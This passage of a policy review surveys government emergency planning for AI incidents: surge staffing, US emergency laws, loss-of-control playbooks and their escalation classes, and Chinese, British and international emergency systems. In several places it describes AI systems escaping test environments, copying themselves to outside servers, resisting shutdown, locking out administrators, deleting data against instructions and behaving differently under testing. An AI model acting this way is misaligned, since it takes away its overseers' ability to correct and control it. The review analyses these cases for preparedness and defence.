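In two of these, the government runs the system that fails, so emergency powers over private companies would not help. The grid operators can't simply switch off their compromised system either, because they would lose their automated defenses while a foreign attack might be under way. Expert staff would have to find the backdoor and design a safe way for people to override the system while the power stays on. None of the seven crises involves a sudden acceleration of AI research. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy acknowledges that real emergencies may fall outside its list, so it argues for flexible staffing.

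Part of the fourth crisis scenario has already happened. CNAS described the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 as the first publicly known case of AI models escaping an isolated test environment and hacking into an outside system. The agent in the scenario goes further and seeks computing power in Europe, Russia and China.

The hiring rules are a poor match for any of these cases. Even the faster federal procedures routinely take three to six months. At the tenfold speed in Wasil and colleagues' story, three months would hold two and a half years of ordinary research. Each procedure also has its own restriction:

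| Procedure | Advantage | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Shares the cost with the expert's employer | Excludes for-profit companies, including the frontier developers |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Can bring in people from companies | Bars them from work that regular staff already do |
| Schedule A appointment | Allows a wider range of work | Offers no cost-sharing, so the pay gap may put people off |

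Security clearances take even longer, usually several months for Secret, and the highest level can take more than a year. Only US citizens qualify, which excludes much of the field, since most AI researchers with doctorates in the United States were born abroad. Many experts also own shares in their employers and would face conflict-of-interest rules even for a job lasting a few weeks.

The most ambitious of the report's six recommendations is a national AI reserve corps of experts, already vetted and cleared by the government, who would train together and receive job protections like those of military reservists. "Zero-hour" contracts, which keep experts on call, would be quicker to arrange. The report also recommends faster clearances, a new hiring authority, better recruiters and an inventory of the experts agencies already employ. The inventory is the cheapest of these and probably the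 place to start, because even the government has no complete list of cleared AI specialists.

### Powers already in law

Egan and colleagues organize their recommendations around three capacities. "Situational awareness" means knowing what AI can do, and to improve it they want Congress to give CAISI $59.2 million a year, up from the $10–20 million it received in fiscal year 2025. "Policy agility" means changing rules quickly. "Incident response" means containing the damage. For this they recommend joint exercises, a formal review after each incident, and having AI companies help update CISA's playbooks.

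Policy agility is the most distinctive of these. A federal rule typically takes two to three years from proposal to final form. Egan and colleagues propose that the White House science office and the National Security Council lead a permanent group, similar to the Cyber Response Group, to write policy playbooks in advance. Each playbook would list the powers officials could use against a given risk and whom they must inform. Congress would receive reports at least quarterly and could set conditions that require a more detailed one.

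The report also reviews emergency laws that such a playbook could use. Applied to the tenfold scenario, where an American company is accelerating its own research, each has an obvious weakness:

| Law or power | What it allows | Weakness in this scenario |
|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act | A presidential declaration activates powers in more than 130 other laws | Creates no power of its own |
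| Defense Production Act | Broad influence over industry, including demands for information | Its main powers expired in September 2025, and Congress had not renewed them by November 1 |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Control of international transactions | The emergency must come largely from abroad |
| CISA emergency directives | Orders to federal civilian agencies, with deadlines of hours or days | Don't cover an AI company's own research |
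| Fast-track rulemaking | Agencies can skip advance public comment for "good cause" | The agency still needs a law that lets it regulate the company |

A renewed Defense Production Act might be the best option, but critics objected even when President Biden used it only to collect reports. As Egan and colleagues describe them, none of these laws clearly lets an official stop a company's training run. The international economic powers would more easily cover a foreign government's theft of model weights, but the weights would already be gone by then.

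*How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, points out that CISA coordinates the national response but has no clear power to direct other agencies in a crisis. It proposes a physical operations center where the agencies would work side by side.

### What agencies and legislators have taken up

Drills have made the most visible progress, and they began before Wasil and colleagues published. According to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024), a notice from the water sector's security information center, CISA ran the federal government's first AI incident exercise with industry on June 13, 2024. More than 50 experts spent four hours on a simulated cyber incident. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise* describes a second exercise, which tested a draft playbook with AI companies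 and operators of critical infrastructure. CyberScoop reported that CISA published the playbook the following year. The playbook covers security threats to AI systems, so it fits the stolen-weights scenario much better than the tenfold one.

The closest thing to a drill for rapid capability gain has come from outside the government. In the "Day After AGI" exercises at RAND, participants play members of the National Security Council's top committee and advise the president on a crisis caused by frontier AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of work.)

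Wasil and colleagues had recommended whistleblower protection before Senator Chuck Grassley and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The act would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" from AI, even if no one has broken a law. Egan and colleagues later endorsed its aims. The bill had not moved beyond committee by November 1, 2025.

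The federal government moved away from compulsory reporting when the Trump administration revoked the Biden order in January 2025, as the Federation of American Scientists had feared a new administration might. By November 2025, Egan and colleagues described all information-sharing by AI companies with the federal government as voluntary. Some of the testing has continued voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic reported in September 2025 that work with CAISI had helped them find weaknesses in their safeguards.

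Incident response has the clearest federal follow-up, though it stems from the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a May 2026 workshop, describes two projects at CAISI and its parent institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One would update cybersecurity guidance for attacks on AI systems, and the other would produce recommendations for misuse and malfunction. The Action Plan also directed NIST to help equip incident response teams, for example with portable "fly-away kits". Of these measures, this comes closest to the surge-staffing proposals, but the kits would be of little use without experts.

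The second project could eventually give officials the kind of response plan that Wasil and colleagues wanted. But its working definition counts an incident only when an AI system has "caused harm". Unless NIST broadens this definition, a model that makes its developer's research ten times faster would not count as an incident until it caused harm.

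## Response plans for AI systems that escape control

The readiness plans above mainly aim to warn officials before a company loses control of a model. Three other plans give more detail on what governments should do about a system that nobody controls. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) covers detection, escalation and containment. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, grades loss of control by the damage it causes and proposes limits on what AI systems can access. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out the most explicit graded responses, from isolating one system to shutting down power grids.

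### Deciding that control is lost

Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Companies handle escalation differently in their safety frameworks, and experts disagree about which capabilities could lead to loss of control and which warning signs are reliable. RAND's own definition covers situations where human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic results, but officials could easily disagree about what is adequate.

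Official definitions of loss of control differ on how severe an incident must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, that covers an incident in which a coding system deleted a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. The International AI Safety Report's definition excludes that incident because the user regained control easily. In *Reframing AI loss of control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) think the confusion arises because writers on the subject rarely establish what control is before describing its loss.

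Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who wrote Apollo's playbook, tried to settle the matter by looking at what researchers have in mind when they use the term. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four prominent definitions. Only 12 had enough detail for them to estimate the economic damage. From these they derived three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. None of the 12 scenarios falls here.
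- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Eight scenarios fall here, including one in which an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and people eventually take those systems offline.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would. The other four scenarios fall here.

The threshold between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion in damage. Stix and colleagues at Apollo got this figure by adjusting a threshold from a 2011 Department of Homeland Security risk assessment for inflation. The assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, but it set a much lower threshold, $100 million, for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. If an AI system did $500 million of damage to a power network, that would be a national-level event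 by the department's standard but only a Deviation by Apollo's.

A second problem affects the cases officials would most want to catch early. Stix and colleagues meant to grade incidents on severity and on persistence, which is how hard the harm is to stop. They then used the same dollar estimate for both, so an incident can't score high on one and low on the other. A model that had copied itself to outside servers but done no damage would count as a Deviation because it had cost almost nothing so far, even though stopping it might be very hard. The playbook lists such mismatched cases as a subject for future research and includes a warning that some Deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine", which is a good reason to investigate small incidents before anyone can estimate their cost.

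### Limits before an incident

Despite its title, the playbook is mostly about prevention. Stix and colleagues set Deviation aside once they have defined it, and they recommend the same measures for Bounded and Strict loss of control. Because researchers can't yet say which capabilities make a system dangerous in this way, the measures restrict its surroundings:

- **Deployment context** is the setting and the task. Stix and colleagues single out critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as high-stakes settings, and they would never let an AI system directly control nuclear weapons.
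- **Affordances** are the means of acting that a system has, such as internet access or the ability to run code.
- **Permissions** are what the system may do with those means.

A system that summarizes maintenance records for a water utility, for example, needs to read the records but not operate the valves. An agency could apply this test to its own purchases now, without new law. Including AI research matters for rapid capability gain because work in which models help build their successors would then receive the strictest scrutiny.

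Stix and colleagues expect these limits to erode as companies and governments find it profitable to give AI systems more access. Society would then reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a capable system has enough access to cause a disaster if its goals diverge from people's or it malfunctions. Since nobody can rule out a malfunction, they conclude that every deployment would risk a disaster and that one would probably happen eventually.

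Whether a disaster eventually becomes likely depends on how the risk changes over time. If each deployment carried a constant risk of one in a thousand, the chance of at least one disaster over a thousand deployments would be about 63%. If the risk started at 1% and halved with each generation of systems, the total would never exceed 2%. Stix and colleagues don't estimate these odds, so their argument is a reason to prepare but not a forecast. One item in their list of preparations is "easy-to-enact emergency response plans", but they don't specify which agency would be responsible for the plans or what would trigger them.

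Somani and colleagues give more detail on who should do what. Governments would agree with developers on a definition and detection criteria, keep track of computing resources, consider mandatory reporting, protect employees who disclose dangers, and help secure model weights. Developers would write escalation protocols, rehearse them, and prepare containment measures that are "rapid and flexible". This division suits an incident inside a developer's own data center, where its engineers know the system and can turn off the machines.

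Containment works less well once a system has left its developer's servers. Somani and colleagues warn that it may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. A developer can't order another company to turn off its servers. A government might be able to, but their report's twelve main recommendations don't include a power to do so.

### Circuit-breakers and escalation

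Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Wichita State University and the Transformative Futures Institute, considers how to respond once prevention has failed. He adopts the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, which covers cases where regaining control is either impossible or extremely costly. If it is impossible, no response would help, and governments can only try to make such cases less likely in advance. If it is extremely costly, he bases the response on the cause.

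Control can be lost by accident, without any system trying to escape. For instance, many AI systems might interact faster than people can follow and compete for electricity or financial liquidity until they deplete it. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers for such incidents because breaking the connection between the systems stops the problem. A circuit-breaker cuts the connection automatically when a system crosses a limit that engineers chose in advance. People then investigate and reset the breaker. Stock exchanges halt trading in this way when prices fall very fast, and nuclear reactors have automatic shutdown systems.

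In an adversarial incident, an AI system deliberately works against human control and may adapt to each countermeasure. Gruetzemacher recommends escalating the response in steps. Officials authorize each step, with more senior officials approving the more severe ones. A step stays in force until officials verify that the threat is gone. The idea comes from the escalation ladders of nuclear strategy. He uses it mainly to keep the response proportionate, while nuclear strategists also wanted to signal resolve to an opponent.

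Either kind of incident can fall into one of three classes, according to how much infrastructure the response would disrupt:

| Class | Disruption | Escalation (adversarial) | Circuit-breakers (accidental) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One data center at most | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system, use of other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, points where a person must approve |
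| 1 | Significant restrictions on infrastructure | Cutting networks, denying computing power, coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks, emergency limits on computing |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, disconnecting infrastructure across borders |

The table lists circuit-breakers specific to Class 2, but Gruetzemacher writes elsewhere in the paper that they are generally unsuitable for that class because a false alarm would be so destructive. He would consider them only in extreme cases, such as when people could no longer carry out containment themselves.

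Class 0 does not fit his definition well because it includes incidents that a developer can stop trivially, where regaining control is neither extremely costly nor impossible. In his example, an agent spreads harmful software before anyone shuts it down. Cleaning up the damage would be expensive, but regaining control would not. A government that used the definition to decide when to activate the plan might therefore not activate it for Class 0, the lowest level, where action is cheapest.

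Gruetzemacher's framework also lacks a legal basis. He calls for regulators who can order emergency shutdowns and for "national security-level authorization frameworks" for escalation, but he names no agency or statute for either. Officials could use the framework only after someone identified an existing law that authorizes it or passed a new one, as with the 48-hour plan from Wasil and colleagues.

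### A Class 1 response, step by step

Gruetzemacher's steps are clear enough to apply to a hypothetical Class 1 incident, though he doesn't follow one from start to finish. Suppose a model has copied itself from its developer's data center to rented servers in two American cloud regions and one in Europe, and resists the developer's attempts to shut it down. Its resistance makes the incident adversarial, and its spread beyond one data center makes it Class 1.

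Officials first have to decide whether the response is worth its cost. Gruetzemacher suggests that the threshold for a class of measures should be roughly the damage those measures would themselves cause. Officials should compare this with the damage a shutdown would prevent, since it can't undo what has already happened. If shutting down the three regions would cost $10 billion and the model would otherwise do $50 billion of further harm, acting is worthwhile if officials think there is at least a one in five chance that the threat is real. Waiting until actual losses reached $10 billion would lose much of the benefit.

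**Containment** stops the model from operating freely. Officials would have cloud companies shut down the affected clusters, cut network connections and disable or recall any robots the model controls. The model's files can survive this stage as long as it can't act. To act on the European servers, the US government would need another government's cooperation or would have to violate its sovereignty. Containment also assumes that the model depends on infrastructure authorities can identify and reach, and they would have to check that assumption.

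**Neutralization** removes the model from the servers before they come back online. Without this step, the same system could start again as soon as officials restored service. Engineers would inspect the machines and restart them in a "safe mode" for diagnosis. Replacing the equipment would give more confidence, but Gruetzemacher thinks governments are unlikely to pay for that unless the damage is already close to existential. Neutralization may be the slowest stage because officials have to become confident that no working copy remains. Every extra day of closure adds to the cost.

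**Recovery** restores what the incident and the response have damaged. Gruetzemacher prioritizes government, digital infrastructure, financial institutions and supply chains, and warns that network outages lasting several days could cause severe supply shocks. He would also judge a recovery by whether it preserves democratic government and leaves people free to change course later. By that standard, a recovery would be poor if an emergency order left one agency permanently in charge of commercial computing, even if all systems worked again.

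The same incident might end much sooner if it were accidental. If trading agents in the three regions had fallen into a destructive loop, a circuit breaker could separate them, engineers could disable whatever was coordinating them, and service could resume.

### Recognizing the type in time

The choice between a quick reset and a long closure depends on a diagnosis, but Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside the paper's scope. He says the response should still work even when both perform poorly. This is plausible for a circuit breaker tied to a simple measure such as transactions per second, because it can trip without anyone knowing why the limit was crossed. It is much less plausible for escalation, because an official must believe there is an adversary before authorizing the first serious step.

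Gruetzemacher expects that, without significant regulation, only developers will be able to stop an adversarial incident while it is still Class 0, and he wants them to write their own incident plans. But their detection methods may fail. According to Somani and colleagues, these methods rely on tests before release and on the companies' own monitoring, with limited outside checking, and a model may behave differently during a test. If a model's weights are public, people can run and modify it with little oversight.

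The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) addresses part of this gap with warning indicators and a severity scale. The scale's top level, 5, applies when "corrective measures" have become ineffective and harm is occurring at scale. Officials could assign that level only after their measures had failed, so the lower levels would have to trigger the response. The Institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually in most cases, which would give officials more time to notice it but no obvious moment to act.

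The evidence of an incident may also be split among organizations. Gomez, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, concludes that triggers for international action work only if it is clear what counts as an incident, including a pattern of smaller ones, and who has which data at each stage. In the hypothetical above, the developer would know that its model had resisted shutdown, while the cloud companies would see only unusual customers. Neither alone would have enough evidence to classify the incident.

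*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one of RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, which ran the same scenario, a massive cyberattack, four times with different groups of players. In the first round, players didn't know who was responsible, and they chose very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. In the second round, set about a week later, the organizers told them that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack. In a real crisis, nobody would be there to tell officials the cause, and a week might be too long to wait to find out.

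Four runs of one scenario can't show how real officials would behave, but they suggest that Gruetzemacher's two types are only part of the problem. Officials would also have to rule out an ordinary attack by a foreign government, against which cutting off an AI company's servers might be useless.

Responders who correctly establish that AI systems are responsible may still mistake an adversarial incident for an accidental one, or the reverse. In the first case, they may reset the breaker after a brief investigation and release the system again. In the second, they may keep networks closed for days while they search for an enemy that doesn't exist, and they would find it hard to prove that there is none. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that telling the two apart is very important and that he hasn't explained how to do it. One of his accidental categories covers AI systems whose collective behavior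 looks adversarial, though none of them intends it.

A cautious government could use a circuit-breaker first in both cases and reset it only after ruling out an adversary. The safe mode would make this easier, since engineers could examine systems without fully reconnecting them. However, this approach would slow recovery from real accidents, and fast recovery is the main advantage of a circuit-breaker.

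Circuit breakers don't suit some other accidents. Gruetzemacher also counts it as an accident when people slowly lose control by depending on AI for years and forgetting how to manage without it. No limit would be crossed on a particular day, and disconnecting the systems would cause the harm people feared. His rule that a broken breaker should disconnect by default makes sense for trading software but could be dangerous if the AI is keeping a power grid stable.

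### The damage from a Class 2 shutdown

Gruetzemacher thinks the rapid shutdown of critical infrastructure under Class 2 would almost certainly be catastrophic, "likely affecting billions" by disrupting medical care, food and water. He does not estimate deaths or economic losses, so nobody can yet apply his cost threshold to this class. He would reserve Class 2 for cases where humans are about to lose power over the future, and would require approval at the highest political level.

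He also requires extremely high confidence that the threat is real, but admits that officials may be unable to reach it quickly. An AI system that justified a Class 2 response would be moving fast, and a shutdown might accomplish less the longer officials spent confirming the threat. If they acted with 90% confidence, they would accept a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe in response to a threat that wasn't real.

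Gruetzemacher considers avoiding the delay with protocols that might start the shutdown by default if officials couldn't reach the people who run the infrastructure. But a conventional cyberattack or a severe solar storm could also cut communications, and a default shutdown could then turn a serious emergency into a global one. Governments would need a separate test for AI involvement before adopting such a rule, which again requires the detection methods that the framework leaves out.

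### Building resilience first

Gruetzemacher argues that governments should address the problem of collateral damage by first building resilience, before any incident. Part of this is keeping any loss of control reversible. Robots' hardware could require regular authorization from equipment under human control, and large power plants could keep physical shutdown controls that no cyberattack can bypass. These measures are meant to rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a far more capable system can't get around.

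The other part is to prepare food, medicine and backup power so that the country can survive a shutdown of networks or the grid. Leaders who know that the country can withstand a shutdown are more likely to order one when they should. Gruetzemacher adds that these preparations would make the threat of a shutdown more credible and might deter an AI system from trying to take control. The deterrence claim is speculative because it depends on how such a system would weigh its chances.

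The case for food and power reserves is much stronger than the case for any particular Class 2 measure. Reserves would help in an accidental or adversarial AI incident, a pandemic, or a foreign cyberattack, so they would be worth funding even if officials misdiagnosed the cause. In July 2026, RAND separately argued that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy. Its paper cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies already adopting AI reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents, so many firms may lack the controls that Gruetzemacher wants at the lowest level.

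He calls resilience politically tractable because it doesn't require anyone to slow AI development. That is probably true of stockpiles but less obvious for new shutdown hardware across the power industry. He concedes that finding every scenario to guard against would take significant resources and that it's unclear which organization could manage it. He also reports that no country has acted on existing research into feeding people after a global catastrophe. He doesn't discuss the risk that a government confident of surviving a shutdown might order one on weaker evidence.

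Successful resilience measures would reduce the harm from a mistaken shutdown, but an official would still have to classify the incident to know whether to reset a breaker or keep it open.

### Government use

Legislators have addressed loss of control but have not adopted these plans. California's SB 53 includes it among the incidents developers must report. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy assess how likely it is, and the European code of practice requires developers to assess and reduce the risk. All three predate Apollo's playbook, so they are evidence of interest in the problem but not of the playbook's influence. Researchers have also examined the British government's readiness.

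There is no public sign that any government has adopted Gruetzemacher's classes or run a drill based on them. In the RAND exercise, which RAND started and funded itself, many participants doubted that current capabilities would be enough and thought an effective response might be nearly impossible when agents had already spread so widely. They wanted a plan written in advance for finding and shutting down compromised systems, including robots. They also noted that the government would depend on network owners for information about what the agents were doing.

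## Graded emergency systems in China, Britain and international bodies

Gruetzemacher's classes of response have no agency or statute behind them. China, by contrast, had agencies, a law and graded warnings for emergencies long before anyone considered using them for AI, and researchers are now proposing how to do so. Britain has broad emergency powers that ministers could try to apply to AI. Several writers also want to extend the international treaties on disease and nuclear accidents to AI.

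### China's general emergency system

Since the early 2000s, China has organized emergency management under the formula "One Plan, Three Systems". The "plan" is a hierarchy of written emergency plans, from the national plan down to those of counties and individual enterprises. The three systems are the institutions that take command, the procedures they follow and the laws that authorize them. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) credit this arrangement with making responsibilities clear and mobilizing resources quickly.

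China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and rebuilding. For a flood, these would include building levees, watching river levels, evacuating towns and repairing the damage.

During the monitoring phase, officials can issue blue, yellow, orange or red warnings, in ascending order of severity. At blue or yellow, local governments activate their plans, watch more closely and advise the public. At orange or red, they can also put rescue teams on standby, move people out of danger and close vulnerable sites. Chinese officials can therefore use these powers before a disaster happens, whereas a higher level on the American cyber scale adds almost no authority over private companies.

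The law applies the colours to natural disasters, accidents and public health emergencies, where someone can usually measure the approaching danger. Forecasters can tell an official how high a river will be tomorrow. Nobody has an equivalent way to measure danger from AI, so an official would have little basis for choosing between yellow and orange.

### How AI entered the national plan

In February 2025 China's leadership released a new National Emergency Response Plan. It lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention", alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security. Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

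Zhang and colleagues define AI catastrophes as events that cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, and they take the list as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering such events. The list is weak evidence for this, since it also includes breaches of network data security, most of which cause no deaths. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260 publishes with China's computer emergency response team, is better evidence, though it is not binding. It names weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control as risks, and its 2025 update made preventing loss of control a governing principle.

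TC260 also wrote the first Chinese emergency guide for generative AI, publishing a draft in December 2024 and issuing the guide in September 2025. The guide follows the four phases, recommends automated monitoring of user inputs and model outputs, and sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The categories come from an existing standard for cybersecurity incidents and suit AI-generated attacks, tampering and hidden backdoors, but they would be hard to apply to a model that has become much more capable without causing an incident.

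### Capability thresholds in the four phases

To fill this gap, Zhang and colleagues propose that Chinese regulators require frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits in advance to safety measures that apply once its model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Each policy lists the thresholds, the tests that show whether a model has crossed them, and the measures that follow. An earlier version of their paper appeared in 2025 as *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*.

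In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened protection of Claude Opus 4's weights and made the model harder to misuse because the company could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold in Anthropic's own policy. The policy did not require evidence that the model had caused harm.

The paper suggests measures for all four phases, but frontier safety policies themselves mainly serve the first two:

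| Phase | Developers and computing providers | The state |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Set thresholds and plan safeguards for each; share information about threats | Require a safety policy before registering a model; open a channel for reports; help develop standard tests |
| Monitoring and early warning | Test models regularly; watch for suspicious requests and for models copying themselves | Add catastrophic risks to the required assessment; help providers look for escaped models |
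| Response and rescue | Fix the model, restrict access to it or cut off its hardware | Receive reports; possibly supply approved experts |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigate without assigning blame; revise safeguards | Join exercises based on past incidents |

Zhang and colleagues compare their emphasis to preferring fire-resistant building codes over fire escapes, though they acknowledge that response and recovery need more than safety policies. In the response phase, the paper has companies restrict their own models, but it doesn't identify which agency would order a company to do so if it refused, or under which law. Chinese authorities may have ways to force compliance that the paper doesn't discuss.

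The proposal could build on an existing process, an advantage that an American plan would lack. Since August 2023, companies have had to register any generative AI service that could influence public opinion and pass a security assessment before offering it to the public. Regulators could add dangerous-capability tests to this process without creating a licensing system, which current US policy rules out. The current assessment covers 31 risks, mostly concerning content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. In a February 2024 draft, companies were also told to consider whether AI might replicate itself, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons.

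But the assessment takes place before a public release, so a company that used a new model only to speed up its own research could go a long time without an assessment. Rapid capability gain would probably begin with this kind of internal use. The safety policies could help, since Zhang and colleagues want developers to test their models at set intervals and restrict internal access to the most dangerous ones. For this to work, regulators would have to enforce those commitments between releases as well as when a company registers a model.

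They would also have to decide how far to trust companies' own thresholds, and the paper leaves open whether the state should set them instead. Companies have a weak record of keeping voluntary commitments. Three Chinese companies promised at the 2024 Seoul AI summit to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so by December 2025, and neither had five of the other seventeen signatories. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a reason to write such policies into binding rules. It is a good reason, but binding rules with badly chosen thresholds would still fail to catch dangerous cases.

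In early 2026 the open-source AI agent OpenClaw spread quickly through technology companies and local governments in China. The industry ministry's vulnerability database warned that someone could take over the agent or mislead it into unauthorized actions. The computer emergency response team warned that it might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or production data. Central regulators then restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. The case shows that the Chinese state can act before a catastrophe, on evidence of how software behaves. But because the state owns or runs the organizations it restricted, the case is a poor guide to how it would handle a private developer unwilling to stop an internal project.

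### Britain's general powers

The British central government recognizes three levels of emergency: significant, serious and catastrophic. One department leads the response at the lowest level. At the higher levels, ministers and officials coordinate through COBR, the government's crisis committee, and the prime minister leads the response to a catastrophic emergency. The levels determine who takes charge, and ministers would turn to the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 for new legal powers.

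Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Threats to welfare include loss of life and disruption to money, food, energy or communications. The government can make the regulations only if the need is urgent and existing law may not be enough. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though the government can make new ones. No government has used these powers, even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

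An escaped model that was disrupting payments or the power supply would probably meet this definition. Emergency regulations can allow officials to confiscate or destroy property, so they could plausibly cover a British data center running the model. The tenfold research acceleration described by Wasil and colleagues would be much harder to fit within the definition. The Act covers an emergency that is "about to occur", but ministers would have to persuade Parliament within a week that a company's research speed threatened serious damage, probably relying on the company's own figures. If the company trained its models in the United States, the regulations would not apply to its main data centers.

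*The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* quotes two researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks. They accept that "AI models could be widely proliferated within a few years" and call for measures to anticipate, prevent, prepare and respond. If they are right, a power to shut down one developer would become less useful over time, because other people would hold copies of similar models. The government would need powers over the companies that host those copies, and ways to protect hospitals and banks while the models kept running.

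Chatham House, a policy institute in London, published a more specific design for national powers in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026). It recommends that governments adopt contingency powers that take effect automatically when pre-defined conditions occur. Officials could then demand data quickly, impose temporary restrictions on operations and contact other governments, while courts and transparency rules would limit misuse. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues also write that the British government pledged to regulate AI but has focused instead on attracting American investment.

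Automatic activation would avoid the delay that might occur while ministers debate whether an emergency exists, which is the main weakness of using the 2004 Act for a fast-moving incident. But a badly written trigger would also do more harm. A rule that activated the powers whenever a model passed a certain test could give officials control over a harmless product, and it would give companies a strong reason to avoid the test. One way to reduce this risk is to have the trigger activate only the power to demand data, and to require a minister's decision before any restriction on operations.

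Chatham House also wants governments to give AI safety institutes a formal role in crisis response and the money to carry it out. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models and conducts research but has no power to command a response. The National Cyber Security Centre is the obvious model, since it became central to Britain's response to the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack.

### Declaring a global AI emergency

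Proposals for an international declaration draw mostly on two treaties. Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing that an outbreak may be an international emergency. The WHO's director-general consults a committee of experts and then decides whether to declare one. The second treaty is a convention that states agreed on within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. It requires a country to report a nuclear accident if the radiation could affect its neighbours, but it does not provide for declaring an emergency.

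Jon Truby, who works on AI law at the National University of Singapore, would combine features of both. His late 2025 article *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* defines an AI emergency as an extraordinary event that arises from the development, use or malfunction of AI, risks severe harm across borders and is too much for any one country to handle. The Future Society's *International AI Governance* focuses on the reporting and warning systems that would have to exist first.

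| Model or proposal | Who declares or acts | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations | The WHO director-general | An extraordinary event that could spread disease between countries and may need a joint response | Temporary recommendations that countries need not follow |
| Nuclear accident convention | The country where the accident happened | A radioactive release that could affect another country | Affected countries and the International Atomic Energy Agency get notice and data |
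| Truby | A coordinator within the United Nations system | An emergency under his definition, even if AI is only a suspected cause | Governments consult, warn the public and may slow risky AI services or run infrastructure manually |
| Chatham House | National governments, and international bodies within their existing mandates | A breach of agreed "red lines" | Prepared national powers, response protocols and draft agreements come into use |
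| The Future Society | No declaring body named | Incidents that common reporting and early warning reveal | Governments share information and coordinate containment |

Truby's most useful addition is to include suspected causes. Under his rule, the players in RAND's exercise could have raised the alarm before they knew who was attacking. But so many services now use AI that it could plausibly have caused almost any large outage. The other parts of the definition would have to exclude ordinary failures, and officials would have to apply them within hours.

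The definition includes AI "development" and refers to a risk of harm, so it could in principle cover an acceleration in a company's research that has hurt nobody. But it also requires that an emergency exceed any one country's capacity, and the government of the country where the company operates might insist that it had the situation under control. Other governments would have little evidence to contradict it.

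Truby argues that governments already have the legal tools and now need to agree how and when to use them. This is true of much of the communication side of his plan, since existing telecommunications agreements let responders bring in satellite equipment quickly. It is doubtful for containment, because none of the US emergency laws that Egan and colleagues describe clearly lets an official stop a training run. Truby wants governments to check whether their emergency powers cover AI infrastructure, which suggests he isn't certain they do.

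A UN coordinator would therefore depend on national governments, as the WHO does. It could recommend that a company slow a service, but a government would have to order it. Only the Security Council could make such a measure binding on all states, and the United States and China, which have most of the leading developers, could each veto it.

### Who speaks first, and what they can see

Experience with the health regulations suggests that a declaration may also come late. The WHO's committee was divided over whether COVID-19 was an emergency when it met on January 22 and 23, 2020, and the director-general declared one on January 30. A week's delay would do far more harm in Wasil and colleagues' tenfold scenario.

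A regional body may declare an emergency faster than a global one. Global Strategy Lab's *Who Has the Power to Declare a Global Health Emergency* describes how the African Union's health agency, Africa CDC, declared an emergency over mpox in 2024 before the WHO did. An emergency system for AI could similarly let a regional group or a few allied governments raise the alarm while a global body deliberated. The drawback would be occasional contradictory warnings. The Centre for International Law, NUS's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* summarizes Truby's second article, which instead calls for a single authorized channel for communication and containment. That article concerns an AI far more capable than people, and partly addresses who could legitimately negotiate with it on humanity's behalf. A single channel makes more sense in that case, because an AI that could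 persuade officials might otherwise play governments against one another.

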